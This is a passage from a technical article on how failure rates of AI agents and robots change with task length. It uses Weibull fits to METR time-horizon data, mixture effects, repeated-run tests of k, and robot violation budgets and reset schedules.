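| Success rate | Horizon at k = 1 | Horizon at k = 0.6 | Horizon at k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 times the 50% horizon | 7.4 times | 26 times |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 1/69 | 1/1,160 | 1/93,000 |

With a 59-minute horizon and k = 0.6, an agent would reach 99% success only on tasks of up to 3 seconds, not 51.

The data hardly distinguish the Weibull curve from METR's log-logistic one. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and the log-logistic curve for seven others. The two curves nearly agree where the success rate is between 20% and 80%, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon from the Weibull fit is a twentieth as long as the one from the log-logistic fit. He calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many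 more tasks, most of them very short.

Very long tasks are also scarce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's newest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the failure rate is constant, the rate is 0.017 failures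 per hour of human work, about a fortieth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Whether the rate is constant depends on how success changes with task length, which a longer horizon does not show by itself.

Errors in the human times can also distort k. Multiplying all the times by the same factor leaves k unchanged, but k changes if the factor varies with task length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, raises the possibility that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Interpreted as a hazard rate, this result would mean that agents almost never fail between the second minute and the thirtieth,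 which seems more likely to reflect the choice of tasks than how agents behave.

### How a mixture produces a falling rate

A value of k below 1 can result from a mix of easy and hard tasks, even if agents do not become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half a constant rate of 2 per hour. At the start, the average rate is 1.05. After an hour, agents have failed most of the hard tasks, so 87% of the remaining attempts are on easy ones, and the average rate across all remaining attempts is 0.35. After three hours it is 0.11, about a tenth of the starting rate.

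Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and METR's results show that tasks of similar length do differ greatly. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success and was run six times, as is usual for METR, all six runs would have the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks.

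Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if difficulty varies between tasks in this way, a Weibull fit to pooled results gives only a lower limit on k within a task. A fitted value of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant rates and varying difficulty, the fit gave a k of 0.53.

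Repeated runs of the same task provide more information about k. Let Z be a task's difficulty, so that one run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ). Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)ᵏ), which is also the probability that one run succeeds at an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. This equality holds for every Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If one run succeeds half the time at 60 minutes, two runs both succeed half the time at 30 minutes for k = 1, 19 minutes for k = 0.6 and 38 minutes for k = 1.5.

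This method gives a k of about 1.5 for the median AI model in METR's newer data, so the rate appears to rise. The 95% interval lies entirely above 1 for nine of the ten AI models with the longest horizons, but for none of them when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. Runs that share a cause of failure, such as a fault in the testing system, would make k look too high. The evidence for a rising rate is therefore fragile, though none of Zhao's main analyses gives an interval entirely below 1, which would suggest a falling rate.

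### When a longer task makes its first steps harder

All these fits assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on chains of arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. The model Qwen3-8B attempted each of 100 chains eight times in a 24-step version and eight times in a version that continued to 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs on the short version but 72% on the long one. The difference was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, tested with 48 and 96 steps.

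The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to account for most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b. A long task can therefore fail more often because it is harder from the start. Results recorded only at the end would look the same if the failure rate had instead risen during the task.

Zhao could separate the two explanations because the program checked every step. At a constant rate, the chance of getting all 48 steps right equals the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right in the same runs. In the first experiment, the measured chance was on average 50 percentage points below that square, so on at least some chains errors accumulated faster in the second half. The tasks were arithmetic exercises, not long software projects, but they show that assuming a constant rate can be badly wrong even when every step is of the same kind.

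### From ten seconds to an hour

Suppose a robot has a violation probability of 10⁻⁴ in a 10-second episode. An hour is 360 times as long, so the accumulated hazard over one uninterrupted hour is 360ᵏ times as large.

| k | Growth in hazard | One uninterrupted hour | Eight uninterrupted hours | 360 separate 10-second runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 34 times | 0.34% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 360 times | 3.5% | 25% | 3.5% |
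| 1.5 | 6,830 times | 50% | almost 100% | 3.5% |

All three robots would look identical in 10-second tests.

The cost budget changes in the same way. If the target is an average of 10⁻⁷ violations per hour over hour-long runs, λT gives a budget of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 10 seconds. The correct budget is 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ for k = 0.6, which makes λT about 10 times too strict, and 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for k = 1.5, which makes it about 19 times too lax.

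A designer should not take k from the software tasks. An agent can correct a programming mistake before anyone checks the result, which helps it on long tasks, but a robot cannot undo a collision.

A falling rate may also stop falling. The robot in the earlier example of separating a fixed risk from an hourly rate had violations in 0.20% of its 10-second episodes and 0.29% of its 100-second episodes. A Weibull curve through these two points has a k of 0.16 and gives a violation probability of 0.7% for an eight-hour run. A fixed risk at the start followed by a constant rate fits the same points equally well but gives a probability of 25% for that run.

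### What resets hide

The last column of the table is the same for every k because no run lasts longer than ten seconds. Each run succeeds with probability 1 − 10⁻⁴, so the probability that 360 independent runs all succeed is (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁶⁰, or 96.5%. METR similarly counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

Resets in training therefore hide hazards that build up slowly, such as overheating motors or a drifting position estimate, just as they hid the silently failing sensor in the section on airliners. Running more 10-second episodes will not reveal these hazards.

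If the rate rises over time, resets during operation can reduce the risk. With k = 1.5, resetting the robot every 10 minutes lowers the violation probability for an hour from 50% to 24%. With k = 0.6, the same schedule raises it from 0.34% to 0.70%, because the robot goes through the risky early phase six times. Frequent resets would also increase the risk for the obstacle-dodging arm in the section on emergency braking, since its collision rate was much lower once it had survived the first 2 seconds.

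Zhao tested a reset on the arithmetic chains by giving Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24. The error rate returned to about the level of a short task. Outside an experiment, someone would have to check the intermediate result first, because restarting from a wrong number does not help. Restarting a robot's software also does not reverse physical changes such as motor heating.

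### Testing whether a controller's rate is constant

The designer cannot estimate k from the number of violations per episode if all episodes have the same length. The designer needs the time of the first violation in each episode, and episodes at least as long as the robot will run between resets.

If violations are rare and the rate is constant, their times are spread evenly over the episode. For any k, a fraction 0.5ᵏ of them fall in the first half. Out of 100 violations in hour-long episodes, about 66 would happen in the first 30 minutes for k = 0.6, 50 for k = 1 and 35 for k = 1.5. k can be estimated more precisely from the exact times than from these counts. The average of ln(T/t) over all violations estimates 1/k, where t is the time of the violation and T is the duration of the episode. With 100 violations, the standard error of the estimated k is about 10%.

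The robot with a 10⁻⁴ probability of a violation per 10 seconds would take about 2,800 simulated hours to produce 100 violations if its rate is constant. When violations are common, more of them occur early in the episode even at a constant rate, because fewer episodes are still running later. The designer can correct for this by dividing the hour into intervals and estimating a rate for each, as with episodes that end early.

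Mixtures are a problem for this test too. If some room layouts are more dangerous than others, the pooled rate falls even if the rate is constant in each layout. A mixture of constant rates cannot produce a rising pooled rate, so a rise is good evidence that the rate increases in at least some layouts. If the pooled rate falls, the designer can repeat each layout many times and look at each layout's violation times separately.

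Why the rate falls matters for extrapolation. Suppose half the rooms have a constant rate of 0.1 violations per hour and the other half a rate of 2. A robot that spends an hour in one randomly chosen room has a 48% chance of a violation. A robot that keeps moving between rooms during that hour faces the average rate of 1.05 throughout, so its chance is 65%. Extrapolating from the falling rate measured in single rooms would therefore underestimate the second robot's risk.
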